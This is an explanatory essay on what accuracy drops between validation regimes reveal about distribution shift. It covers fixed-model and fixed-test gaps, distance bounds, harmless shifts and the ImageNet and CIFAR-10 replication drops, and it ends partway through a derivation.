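# What a drop in performance between validation regimes says about distribution shift

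## What exactly is subtracted from what?

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data it is later applied to. A tumour classifier that learned from one hospital's tissue slides may do worse on another hospital's, perhaps because the second hospital stains its slides differently or treats older patients. Researchers usually gauge such a shift by scoring the model on data like its training data, scoring it again on data from elsewhere, and subtracting the second score from the first. They take a large difference as a sign of a large shift.

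There are at least two ways to calculate a drop in performance between validation regimes. They measure different things but often have the same name in the literature, so we need a few definitions to tell them apart.

### Distributions, risk and accuracy

Each example in a classification task has an input x (a slide, a product review, a row of a table) and a label y. A distribution P gives the probability of every pair (x, y). A loss function L puts a price on each prediction; the commonest one in classification, the 0-1 loss, charges 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model f under P is its expected loss:

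R(f, P) = E[L(f(x), y)], where the pairs (x, y) come from P.

Under the 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of misclassification (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*), so accuracy is one minus the risk.

Researchers can't compute the risk exactly because they don't know P, so they estimate it from the share of errors on a finite test set. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 test examples right has a measured accuracy of 90%, but another 1,000 examples from the same source might easily give 89% or 91%. The estimate also requires the test sample to be independent of everything that went into training, including the tuning of settings, a condition that the course text *Estimating the risk with a test sample* calls a warranty.

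Test data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) formally defines test data as ID if their joint distribution of inputs and labels equals that of the training data, and as OOD otherwise.

That joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y | x)P(x) = P(x | y)P(y), and the standard taxonomy classifies shifts by which factor has changed. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, while the probability of each label given an input stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. In label shift, the class proportions change, while the distribution of inputs within each class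 stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate it with two classes that are equally common in training and split 70 to 30 at test time. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes. If a bank moves its definition of default from ninety days late to sixty, the same borrower can get a different label.

These are idealised cases. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs cause the label (a customer's behaviour makes a transaction fraudulent) and label shift for problems where the label causes the inputs (a disease produces symptoms). They also list shifts in which both factors change at once, which in 2012 they considered impossible to solve. Two datasets collected by different teams will often differ in both factors. The terms also vary between papers. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for a change in how labels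 depend on inputs, including the arrival of classes absent from training, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it for changes in the distribution of labels.

### Validation regimes

A validation regime is a rule for which data are used for training and which for scoring. In the simplest regime, the random split, the researcher shuffles all the examples and sets some aside for the test. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher cuts the shuffled data into k parts, trains k times, each time leaving out a different part for scoring, and averages the k scores. Both regimes give ID scores because every part is a sample of the same mixture.

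Other regimes keep groups together, so that all the slides from one hospital, or all the photographs from one camera, go to the same side of the split. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, holds out hospitals for tumour detection, camera traps for wildlife monitoring and individual reviewers for product reviews. Testing on an external dataset, which somebody else collected for their own purposes, goes further. In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) validation, a researcher with several datasets trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each in turn. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies LODO to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, and uses the term "CV-LODO gap" for the difference between the cross-validation score and the LODO score.

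The gap is then

gap = ID score − OOD score,

in percentage points, and it is negative when the OOD score is higher. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) gives exactly this formula for accuracy and describes it as a common metric in language processing and computer vision. Dividing the gap by the ID score gives the relative drop.

### Two designs under one name

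The formula leaves open what the ID score is a score of. Write S for the source of the training data, T for the other source, and acc(S→T) for the accuracy of a model trained on S and tested on T. The OOD score is acc(S→T) in any case. For the ID score there are two candidates:

fixed-model gap = acc(S→S) − acc(S→T)

fixed-test gap = acc(T→T) − acc(S→T)

In a fixed-model comparison one trained model meets two test sets. In a fixed-test comparison one test set serves for two models, one of which had training data from its source and one of which did not. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the two quantities the source drop and the target drop, and note how they are related:

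fixed-model gap = fixed-test gap + [acc(S→S) − acc(T→T)].

The term in brackets compares how well models do on each of the two sources when they are trained and tested on the same source, so it involves no transfer from one to the other. In the thought experiment, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of B and C, so the fixed-model gap is 15 points both times. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and one trained on C scores 70 on C. The fixed-test gaps are therefore 5 points on B and −5 points on C, where the model trained on A does better than the one trained on C.

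Each design holds some things constant and lets others vary:

| What can differ between the two scores | Fixed-model comparison | Fixed-test comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training data | same | **different** |
| Amount and quality of training data | same | can differ |
| Random seed and tuning | same | can differ |
| Test examples | **different** | same |
| Difficulty and label errors of the test set | can differ | same |
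| Base rate (share of positive examples in the test set) | can differ | same |
| Leakage (information about test examples reaching the model in training or preprocessing) | can raise the ID score | can raise the ID score |

A fixed-model comparison needs only one training run and a second test set, but any peculiarity of that second test set affects the gap. A fixed-test comparison avoids this problem but requires a second model, which brings different training data and random variation in training. Leakage can widen the gap in both designs, because near-copies of training examples are more likely to appear in a test set from the same source as the training data.

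Koh and colleagues argue for using the fixed-test design wherever practical, because the fixed-model design does not isolate the effect of the shift. A fair fixed-test comparison needs a training set from T as large as the one from S, which none of their ten datasets could supply. For four datasets, they instead train on a mixture of S and T and test on T, which may slightly understate the ID score because the model has to fit both sources at once. For three others, they use the fixed-model design, and for two, they compare a model's average score with its score on poorly served groups or users. For the last, a set of molecules, they follow earlier practice and compare the official split with a random split of all the data, which changes both the model and the test set.

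The "Gap" column in Koh and colleagues' summary of results reports four different subtractions. For tumour detection across hospitals, the gap is 22.9 points (93.2 against 70.3) with the model held fixed. For wheat-head detection, it is 13.7 points with the test set held fixed. The largest gap, 36.2 points for toxic-comment detection, is the difference between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-off demographic group. They label every row with its design, but a reader who ranks the ten shifts by the "Gap" column alone would be comparing different quantities.

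The name of a regime doesn't always make the design obvious. A CV-LODO gap is a fixed-test comparison, though it looks like a comparison of two test procedures, if the cross-validation runs over all the datasets pooled together and the scores are pooled too. Each example then gets one prediction from a model that saw other examples from its dataset and one from a model that saw none. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) instead keeps an ID test set and makes the *training* set OOD. On Adult Income, a census dataset, the model with ID training data reaches an AUC of 0.809 and the one with OOD training data 0.414. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.414 is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.) The difference of 0.395 then serves as a yardstick, so a method that raises the AUC to 0.745 has closed 84% of it.

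### The first "percent drops"

Both designs were in print by 2011. That year, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros measured how well an object recogniser trained on one image collection works on others. They used six collections then in active use (SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC) and two objects found in all six, cars and people. For the classification task, deciding whether an image contains the object, they trained on 500 positive and 2,000 negative images from one collection. They tested on 50 positives and 1,000 negatives from each of the six, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a classifier ranks images with the object above those without it.

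The result is a six-by-six grid, with training sets as rows and test sets as columns. Torralba and Efros summarised each row by its "self" score, the mean of the other five scores, and the "percent drop" between them, which is the relative drop in a fixed-model comparison. For cars, the self score averaged 53.4 and the score on other collections averaged 27.5, and the drop calculated from these two averages is 48%. The six individual drops range from 7% for PASCAL to 73% for Caltech-101 and average about 40%.

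The person classifiers produced something odder. Trained on PASCAL, the classifier did better abroad than at home, with a drop of −31%; trained on ImageNet, it had a drop of −63%. Taken at face value, moving to foreign data helped. The same grid read by columns, with the test set fixed, gives another answer:

| "Person" classification | Self | Fixed-model gap (row) | Relative drop (row) | Fixed-test gap (column) |
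|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 16.1 | 3.3 | 20% | 6.3 |
| LabelMe | 26.6 | 15.1 | 57% | 14.3 |
| PASCAL | 20.7 | −6.4 | −31% | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 20.7 | −13.2 | −63% | 7.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 99.6 | 74.6 | 75% | 52.9 |
| MSRC | 78.4 | 48.6 | 62% | 33.4 |

Both negative gaps turn positive. On PASCAL's own test images, the PASCAL classifier scores 20.7 and the five outsiders average 13.2; on ImageNet's the figures are 20.7 and 13.1. What pushed the row averages up was two collections that Torralba and Efros themselves identify as the easiest, Caltech-101 and MSRC. The ImageNet classifier scored 76.7 and 61.0 there, against 8.9, 11.1 and 11.8 on the remaining three. (Even the column reading has an exception, since the Caltech-101 classifier scored 22.5 on ImageNet, above ImageNet's own.)

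Averaged over all six collections, both kinds of gap are 20.3 points. The two averages must be equal whenever every dataset serves once as source and once as target for every other, because each off-diagonal cell of the grid then counts equally in both. Calderon and colleagues state this as an equality of expected values. The choice of design therefore matters little when summarizing a complete grid, but it matters a great deal for a claim about one particular pair of datasets, which is the kind of claim most studies make.

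### Points, percentages and a sigmoid

Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, objected to the percent drop on other grounds: it discards the level of the self score. A 75% drop could mean a loss of 75 points for a model that scored 100 on its own dataset, or about 19 points for one that scored only 25. In their experiments with an older type of image feature, cow classifiers trained on ETH80, a collection of objects photographed in a laboratory, dropped by 92.6%, and those trained on MSRCORID by 82.0%. Yet the ETH80 classifiers lost fewer points, roughly 28 against 43, because their self score was only 29.8.

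They proposed a cross-dataset measure instead:

CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Self − Mean Others)/100)).

The S-shaped function is meant to rescale the difference to a range from 0 to 1, with values above 0.5 indicating bias, and more of it "as CD gets close to 1". But CD can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, because both scores lie between 0 and 100, which keeps the exponent between -1 and 1. The highest value in their results for cars and cows is 0.70, for an ETH80 cow classifier whose score fell from 91.9 to an average of about 6. That is an almost complete failure to transfer, but the stated scale, taken literally, would make it look like moderate bias.

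Over so short a range, the curve is also almost straight, and CD is roughly 0.5 plus the gap divided by 400. It ranks classifiers exactly as the plain gap does. The self score affects CD only through the difference, although Tommasi and colleagues credit CD with taking that score into account. Falls from 90 to 30 and from 70 to 10 both give 0.65. The formula gives a value below 0.5 only when the other datasets scored higher than the home one, though they write that such a value can mean a very low self score. Their objection to relative drops is still valid, and reporting the gap in points next to the self score addresses it without a sigmoid.

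The fixed-test tradition still offers a case for ratios. In *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) worked with Amazon reviews of 22 types of product. They defined the transfer loss as e(S,T) − e_b(T,T), where e(S,T) is the error on T of the method under study, trained on S, and e_b(T,T) is the error on T of a plain baseline classifier trained on T, so the two models can differ in method as well as in training data. Because the many domains differed in difficulty, they found the mean of these losses uninformative and added a transfer ratio, e(S,T)/e_b(T,T), which is less sensitive to differences in the in-domain error. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (2012) also favors ratios because a few of the most difficult tasks would dominate an average of differences.

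Their ratio compares errors, though, and it behaves very differently from a relative drop in accuracy. A fall from 98% to 96% accuracy is a relative drop of 2%, and it doubles the error. A fall from 60% to 58% is a relative drop of 3.3%, and it raises the error by a twentieth. The gap is 2 points in both cases, but the first fall is worse by the error ratio and the second is worse by the relative drop in accuracy. None of these three measures can be calculated from another without the ID score, so a report of a drop should always include that score.

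### The gap as a definition of shift

Researchers still subtract in this way, and some now treat the result as the shift itself. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, study whether a large model can learn from labels that a smaller, less accurate model produces, when the smaller model's training data come from a different distribution. They write that they "define distribution shift through the generalization gap":

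ΔR(f) = R(f, P_tuning) − R(f, P_src),

where P_src is the distribution that the smaller model was trained on and P_tuning the one whose examples it then labels. This is a fixed-model comparison. The order of subtraction is reversed because risk counts errors, and under the 0-1 loss ΔR(f) is exactly the drop in accuracy. A large value, in their words, "indicates substantial distribution shift". *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026), on detectors of faults in radio signals, is more cautious with its terms. It sets the severity of a simulated shift separately, and measures how the loss in AUC grows as the severity increases.

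In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues present a divergence D(P_src, P_tuning) as another way to quantify the same thing as ΔR. It is computed directly from the two distributions, and they list maximum mean discrepancy, Kullback–Leibler divergence and optimal transport as candidates. But D depends only on the two distributions and is never negative, while ΔR also depends on a loss function and a model f, and can have either sign. For this reason, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on detecting harmful shift in pretrained models for tabular data, treats the distance between distributions as an unsigned quantity and estimates the accuracy gap as a separate signal.

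## What does a drop prove about the shift, and what does the absence of one prove?

A drop in accuracy puts a lower bound on the distance between the two distributions but no upper bound, so a model can keep its accuracy through a shift of any size.

### From a gap to a distance

Collect every pair (x, y) that a classifier f gets wrong into a set M, its mistake region. The error rate of f under a distribution is then the probability of M under that distribution. If the ID test data come from P and the OOD test data from Q,

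gap = [1 − P(M)] − [1 − Q(M)] = Q(M) − P(M).

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. "The model gets this example wrong" is one such event, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than that. Hence

|gap| ≤ TV(P, Q).

A true gap of 12 points in either direction proves a distance of at least 0.12. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) makes the same observation about inputs, that the change in error equals the change in the probability of the inputs that the model labels wrongly. The version above also allows the labelling rule to change, because its events are sets of input-label pairs.

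The drop can equal the total variation distance. If the only difference between P and Q is that 12% of the probability has moved from examples the model gets right to examples it gets wrong, both are 0.12. Some published bounds are weaker by a factor of two. A corollary in *When to Trust a PFN* puts the limit at 2 TV(P, Q), so a 12-point drop would prove a distance of only 0.06. The proof adds together the increases and decreases in probability between P and Q. Each total equals the total variation distance, but the probability of a mistake can rise by no more than the total of the increases.

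A distance of 0.12 is not large. Two bell curves of equal width are that far apart when their centres differ by 0.3 standard deviations, and still share 88% of their area. The real distance may be much greater, because the gap proves only a minimum.

### When the bound holds

The bound applies only to a model that was fixed before either test set was drawn. Suppose a model has memorised the 1,000 examples in its ID test set and scores 100% on them, but would score only 88% on fresh examples from the same source. A second test set from that source would then show a gap of 12 points, even though the distance between the two distributions is 0.

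The bound also concerns true accuracies, so it doesn't account for sampling error. It holds for accuracy and for other averages of a per-example loss between 0 and 1, but it doesn't apply directly to AUC, which compares pairs of examples. Because P and Q are joint distributions, a gap doesn't prove that the inputs changed. If the bank in the earlier example redefines default, a model's accuracy can fall even though the borrowers are the same.

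The bound doesn't apply to a fixed-test comparison, which scores two models on T. The models make mistakes in different regions, M_S and M_T, so the gap between their scores is T(M_S) − T(M_T). This is the difference between the probabilities of two events under one distribution, and the source S doesn't appear in it. A model trained on 100 examples might do 12 points worse than one trained on 100,000 examples from the same source, even though the distance is again 0.

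Even when the training sets are the same size, a drop may prove only a tiny shift. Suppose both sets have n examples, the learning algorithm is the same, and the scores are averaged over many training runs. The gap can't exceed the distance between the distributions of whole training sets, which is at most n times the distance between the distributions of single examples. With n = 10,000, a 12-point gap proves only that the distance between the single-example distributions is at least 0.000012. Mansour and colleagues also treat the two comparisons as separate questions. Their guarantees for the fixed-test question depend on the learning algorithm and cover a family of methods that penalise complex models, such as support vector machines.

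### Large shifts without a gap

The converse of the bound fails: a small gap doesn't prove a small distance. Consider a model that is right on 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, in a test set with equal numbers of each. After a shift, it does 5 points worse on both kinds of case, but easy cases have become more common:

| | Share before | Accuracy before | Share after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
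| Easy cases | 50% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| Hard cases | 50% | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| All cases | 100% | 85% | 100% | 85% |

The gap is 0, although the model's accuracy fell by 5 points within each group. The new mix alone would have raised overall accuracy to 90%, and the loss within the groups cancelled that rise. The distance is at least 0.25, because the probability of an easy case rose from 0.5 to 0.75.

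*When to Trust a PFN* has a formula that makes the cancellation visible. Let r(x, y) be the density ratio, the density of an example under Q divided by its density under P, so that r = 3 for an example that has become three times as common. Then

gap = E[(r(x, y) − 1) · L(f(x), y)], where the pairs (x, y) come from P,

and L is the 0-1 loss. (The formula assumes that Q produces no examples that are impossible under P.) The loss is 0 wherever the model is right, so only the mistake region contributes. In the table, wrong answers on easy cases rise from 2.5% of all the data to 7.5%, which gives an average r of 3 and adds 0.025 × 2 = 0.05 to the gap. Wrong answers on hard cases fall from 12.5% to 7.5%, which gives an average r of 0.6 and adds 0.125 × (−0.4) = −0.05. If more probability leaves the mistake region than enters it, the gap is negative.

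The gap can be 0 without any cancellation. Suppose that a scanner prints the year in the corner of every slide image, and that software crops the corner before the image reaches the model. All the ID images are marked 2024 and all the OOD images 2025, and they are otherwise alike. The event "this image is marked 2024" has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the distance between P and Q is 1, the largest possible value. The gap is still 0, because the cropped images are alike.

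So a gap of 0 proves only that the model's mistakes are equally probable under both distributions.

### Other ways to measure a shift

Researchers have several alternatives to the gap, and each answers a different question:

| Measure | Question | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | How much more often is this model wrong on the new data? | yes |
| Total variation distance | By how much can the probability of any event differ? | yes, for joint distributions |
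| Discrepancy distance | By how much can the rate of disagreement between two models of a given class differ? | no |
| H-divergence | How well could a model of a given class tell the two sources apart? | no |
| Accuracy of a dataset classifier | How well does this trained model tell them apart? | no |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Are examples more alike within each source than across the two? | no |

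*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons against using total variation distance to measure the shift. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it is defined over every possible event, including many unrelated to the errors of any model in use.

The discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues narrows the events down. For a class H of models and the 0-1 loss, it is

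disc(P, Q) = max |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs of models h and h′ in H.

If h′ supplies the true labels, disagreement with h′ is error. The discrepancy distance is therefore the largest gap that any model in H could have under any labelling rule in H. If the real labelling rule belongs to H and stays the same, no model in H can have a larger gap. The distance can be 0 even when the two distributions differ, as in the example of the year in the corner, if every model in H works on images with that corner cropped out.

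Ben-David and colleagues use a divergence that, for pairs of models and the 0-1 loss, is twice the discrepancy distance. They also allow for a change in labels. Apart from sampling error, their main bound amounts to

gap ≤ disc(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the error on P plus the error on Q of the single model in H for which this sum is smallest. It is large when no one model can do well on both sources. If the best joint model makes 3% errors on one source and 4% on the other, λ is 0.07, and a 12-point gap proves a discrepancy of at least 0.05. That is a smaller number than 0.12, but it tells us something the total variation bound can't, namely that the inputs themselves have changed, and in a way that matters to models of this class.

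They also show how to calculate the simpler H-divergence, which uses single models instead of pairs. They label every example from one source 0 and every example from the other 1, then find the model in H that best separates them, which is a dataset classifier. With the same number of examples from each source, a true accuracy of a proves that the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 50% therefore doesn't prove any shift, and 75% proves a distance of at least 0.5.

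By the same conversion, a 12-point gap corresponds to a dataset classifier that is right 56% of the time. For any gap, a classifier that guesses "new source" when the task model gets an example wrong and "old source" when it gets it right will be correct with probability ½ + gap/2. This classifier uses only whether the task model made a mistake, which is why the gap misses so much of the shift.

Dataset classifiers that use the whole input find differences between almost any datasets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images from each of three large, varied web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. It identified the right collection for 84.7% of held-out images, against 33.3% by chance. For that accuracy to be possible, the total variation distance between pairs of collections must average at least 0.77. A network with only 7,000 parameters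 still reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew several "datasets" from a single collection, and the network could memorise individual images but found no pattern that distinguished the datasets. The high accuracy therefore reflects real differences between the collections, but it doesn't show whether any of them would reduce an object recogniser's accuracy.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no trained classifier. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are. To estimate MMD, one adds the average similarity within each of the two samples and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The result depends on the kernel and doesn't translate directly into accuracy.

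### Detectable but harmless

In practice, too, the distance between two distributions is often a poor guide to how much a shift harms a model. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, distinguished malignant shifts, which damage a model's predictions, from benign ones, which hardly affect them. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable, using views from 0 to 175 degrees, and tested it on views from 180 to 355 degrees. Their statistical tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy didn't drop.

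They even found a shift in the standard split of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose training and test parts researchers usually treat as samples from one distribution. The sixes in the training part lean slightly to the right, and a test comparing them with the sixes in the test part gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This shift was also harmless. With enough data, a test can detect differences far too small to matter, so a tiny p-value isn't evidence of a large shift either.

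In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested whether the distance between distributions can predict how much accuracy a model loses. They took a dozen image classifiers trained on ImageNet, corrupted images, for example by blurring them, and fitted a line relating each measure of distance to the loss of accuracy. They then used these lines to predict accuracy on other datasets without using those datasets' labels.

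On new kinds of artificial corruption, predicting no loss of accuracy gave an average error of 33 points. Using the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of a network's internal features, cut this to 3.9. On natural shifts, such as sketches or newly collected photographs, predicting no loss gave an average error of 23 points, and two measures based on dataset classifiers did not significantly improve on that. MMD reduced the error to about 10 points, but using the model's average confidence as the predicted accuracy gave 9.2. The same distance apparently corresponds to different losses of accuracy in different families of shift.

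Guillory and colleagues' best predictor was the change in the model's average confidence between the two datasets, with an average error of 5.0 points. Unlike the distances, this measure uses the model's predictions. But its error was still 38.9 points on ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that a classifier got wrong.

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a model that classifies a slide image by comparing it with short text descriptions of tumour and normal tissue, on the same five-hospital data as the WILDS tumour task. Three hospitals with the same scanner served as the reference, and the other two each had a different scanner. For each of those two, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 images, half of them with tumours, and divided each batch's distance from the reference data by the typical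 distance of a reference batch.

Input shift at both outside hospitals was about 25 times the baseline, whether measured by MMD or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. But the AUC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. The Mahalanobis distance, which scales differences by the spread of the reference data, was larger for the hospital where the AUC rose, at about 270 times the baseline compared with 130. Guan and Zhou therefore call input shift "unsigned", as *When to Trust a PFN* does, meaning that measures of it respond to any change in appearance, whether or not the change affects the model's decisions.

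This evidence comes from one model and two hospitals, since the 20 batches are repeated samples of the same two shifts. The model hadn't been trained on any of the five hospitals, so the reference data are "in-distribution" only in a loose sense. Neither point weakens the counterexample, in which two shifts that were about equally large by MMD had opposite effects on a single fixed model, in classes of equal size.

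*When to Trust a PFN* covers 14 shifts and two pretrained models. The gaps range from −9.4 points on Adult Income to 83.5 on Covertype, a forest-type dataset. The gap on Adult Income is negative because the shifted data consist of women, fewer of whom have high incomes, so a model that tends to predict low income is right more often.

Seven of the shifts count as benign because their gaps are below 4.8 points. On four of these, the researchers checked how well standard distance measures separate shifted batches from unshifted ones. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation:

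| Dataset | Gap (points) | MMD | Nearest-neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes Readmission | −2.3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Credit Default | 2.8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Folktables | 3.1 | 1.000 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Bank Marketing | 4.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

The distances detect these shifts almost perfectly, so an alarm based on them would go off nearly every time. Calling some of these shifts "benign" is generous, though. The 4.8-point threshold reflects the sampling error of 1,280 test examples, and a 4.4-point loss of accuracy might well matter to a bank. The researchers' own detector, which they designed to respond to harm, also raised false alarms on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission. They attribute this to the density-ratio formula, since a monitor that examines the whole input space will react to changes among examples the model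 gets right, and those changes don't affect the gap.

### A poor distance, but often the right number

The gap has serious faults as a measure of distance between distributions. It can be 0 for datasets that share no examples, and its size usually changes when the source and target are swapped, because the model is then trained on the other dataset. It also requires labels from both datasets, which a hospital may not have until months after it starts using a classifier. A better way to find out whether two datasets differ is to train a model to predict which dataset an example came from.

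A hospital choosing a tumour classifier wants to know instead how often the model will be wrong on the hospital's own slides, and how much worse that is than the advertised performance. A new stain doesn't matter to the hospital if it changes every pixel but no diagnosis. Judged by any distance measure, the model would have looked worse at the second outside hospital in Guan and Zhou's study, although it worked slightly better there than on the reference data. For such a user, the performance gap is the quantity of interest rather than an imperfect stand-in for the shift.

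But a single gap answers this question only for one mix of cases. In the example with easy and hard cases, a clinic with the new mix has lost no accuracy, but a specialist centre that receives only the hard cases would see its accuracy fall from 75% to 70%.

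## Is the new test set harder, or only different?

The specialist centre's hard cases would lower the score of any model, including one trained at the centre. But at a hospital with an unusual stain, a model trained on the hospital's own slides would probably do well. Comparing one fixed model's scores on two test sets doesn't distinguish these situations, because the second set may be harder for every model.

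This can happen even when researchers do their best to make the second test set just like the first.

### Rebuilding two benchmarks

By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same few test sets for almost a decade. Two of the most popular benchmarks were CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht et al., 2018) rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test set from new images and found that deep networks lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) did the same for ImageNet and tested more models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

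Recht and colleagues tried hard to avoid a distribution shift when they built their new CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. The researchers traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and chose new images for the same keywords in nearly the same proportions. Matching keywords matters because a class can contain many images of one unusual type. The most common keyword for the "airplane" class, for example, is "stealth bomber". One researcher took the role of the original student labellers and another reviewed the choices. They removed near-copies of old images, and didn't run any classifier on the new set of about 2,000 images until it was finished.

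For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had done, for images from a similar period. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included images from the old test set, so the researchers could estimate how those images' selection frequencies were distributed in each class. They then sampled ten new images per class to match that distribution.

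### Three parts of the drop

Let P be the distribution behind the old test set and Q the one behind the new. Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts, which in terms of accuracy are:

- adaptivity gap = acc(old test set) − acc(P)
- distribution gap = acc(P) − acc(Q)
- generalization gap = acc(Q) − acc(new test set)

The adaptivity gap is how much years of tuning on the old test images have inflated the scores on them. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new test sets. The generalization gap is only sampling error, because nobody had tuned a model on the new images. With 10,000 images, sampling error is about one point in either direction, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

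The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new test sets, and models with higher scores on the old ones tended to lose slightly less. This is evidence against adaptivity, which many researchers would have suspected. If tuning had fitted the models to quirks of the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exclude a kind of adaptivity that affects every model about equally.

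Another of their experiments makes it less likely that tuning had favoured the official CIFAR-10 test images in particular. They moved those images into the training data, held out a fifth of the old training images instead, and retrained three networks, repeating this for each fifth. If tuning had favoured the official test images, scores on the held-out images should have been lower. A VGG network, a standard type of image classifier, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out images, compared with 93.6% on the official test set and 84.9% on the new one. Near-copies of training images in the old test set also explain little of the drop. They made up about 8% of the set, but leaving them out would only lower a score of 93% to 92.4%.

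That left the distribution gap as the main suspect. To see how much the choice of images matters, Recht and colleagues built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr images:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test set's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 |
| Sample from images with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
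| Take the ten images with the highest frequency in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

Even after the researchers checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels, the rule for choosing images changed average accuracy by 14 points. That is about the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, which dated back to AlexNet. But differences in selection frequency didn't explain the 11.8-point drop on the matched set. The old test set had an average selection frequency of 71%, slightly lower than the matched set's, so the matched set should have been slightly easier.

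### How careful matching made the test set harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching of selection frequencies. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it, but Recht and colleagues had only an estimate from about ten workers. The errors in such estimates average out to zero for any given image, but not across images chosen because of their estimates.

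Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads every time and one fair. Suppose we flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads all ten times, about one in a thousand of them. Their records now match those of the rigged coins, but if we flip these fair coins again, about half the flips will be tails.

The Flickr pool contained many poor images because nobody had filtered it yet, whereas ImageNet's makers had already discarded most of their poor ones. So if seven out of ten workers select a Flickr image and seven out of ten select an old ImageNet image, the Flickr image is more likely to be a poor one that workers selected that often by chance.

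In a simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, the true selection frequency s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution in the pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1. If α and β are both 2, the average frequency is 50% in the pool and 60% in ImageNet.

A perfect filter would turn the pool into a copy of ImageNet by keeping each image with a probability proportional to s, the share of people who would select it. An image with s = 0.8 would then be four times as likely to stay as one with s = 0.2. But the real filter only has k, the number of workers out of n who selected the image. Matching the distribution of k means keeping each image with a probability proportional to α + k, which here is 2 + k. With ten workers, k averages 10s, so an image's chance of staying is proportional to 2 + 10s, and the first image is only 2.5 times as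 likely to stay as the second.

The 10s is the intended filter. The 2 is the same for good and bad images, so it lets in a random sample of the unfiltered pool. In general, the matched set has the distribution

n/(n + α + β) · Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Beta(α, β).

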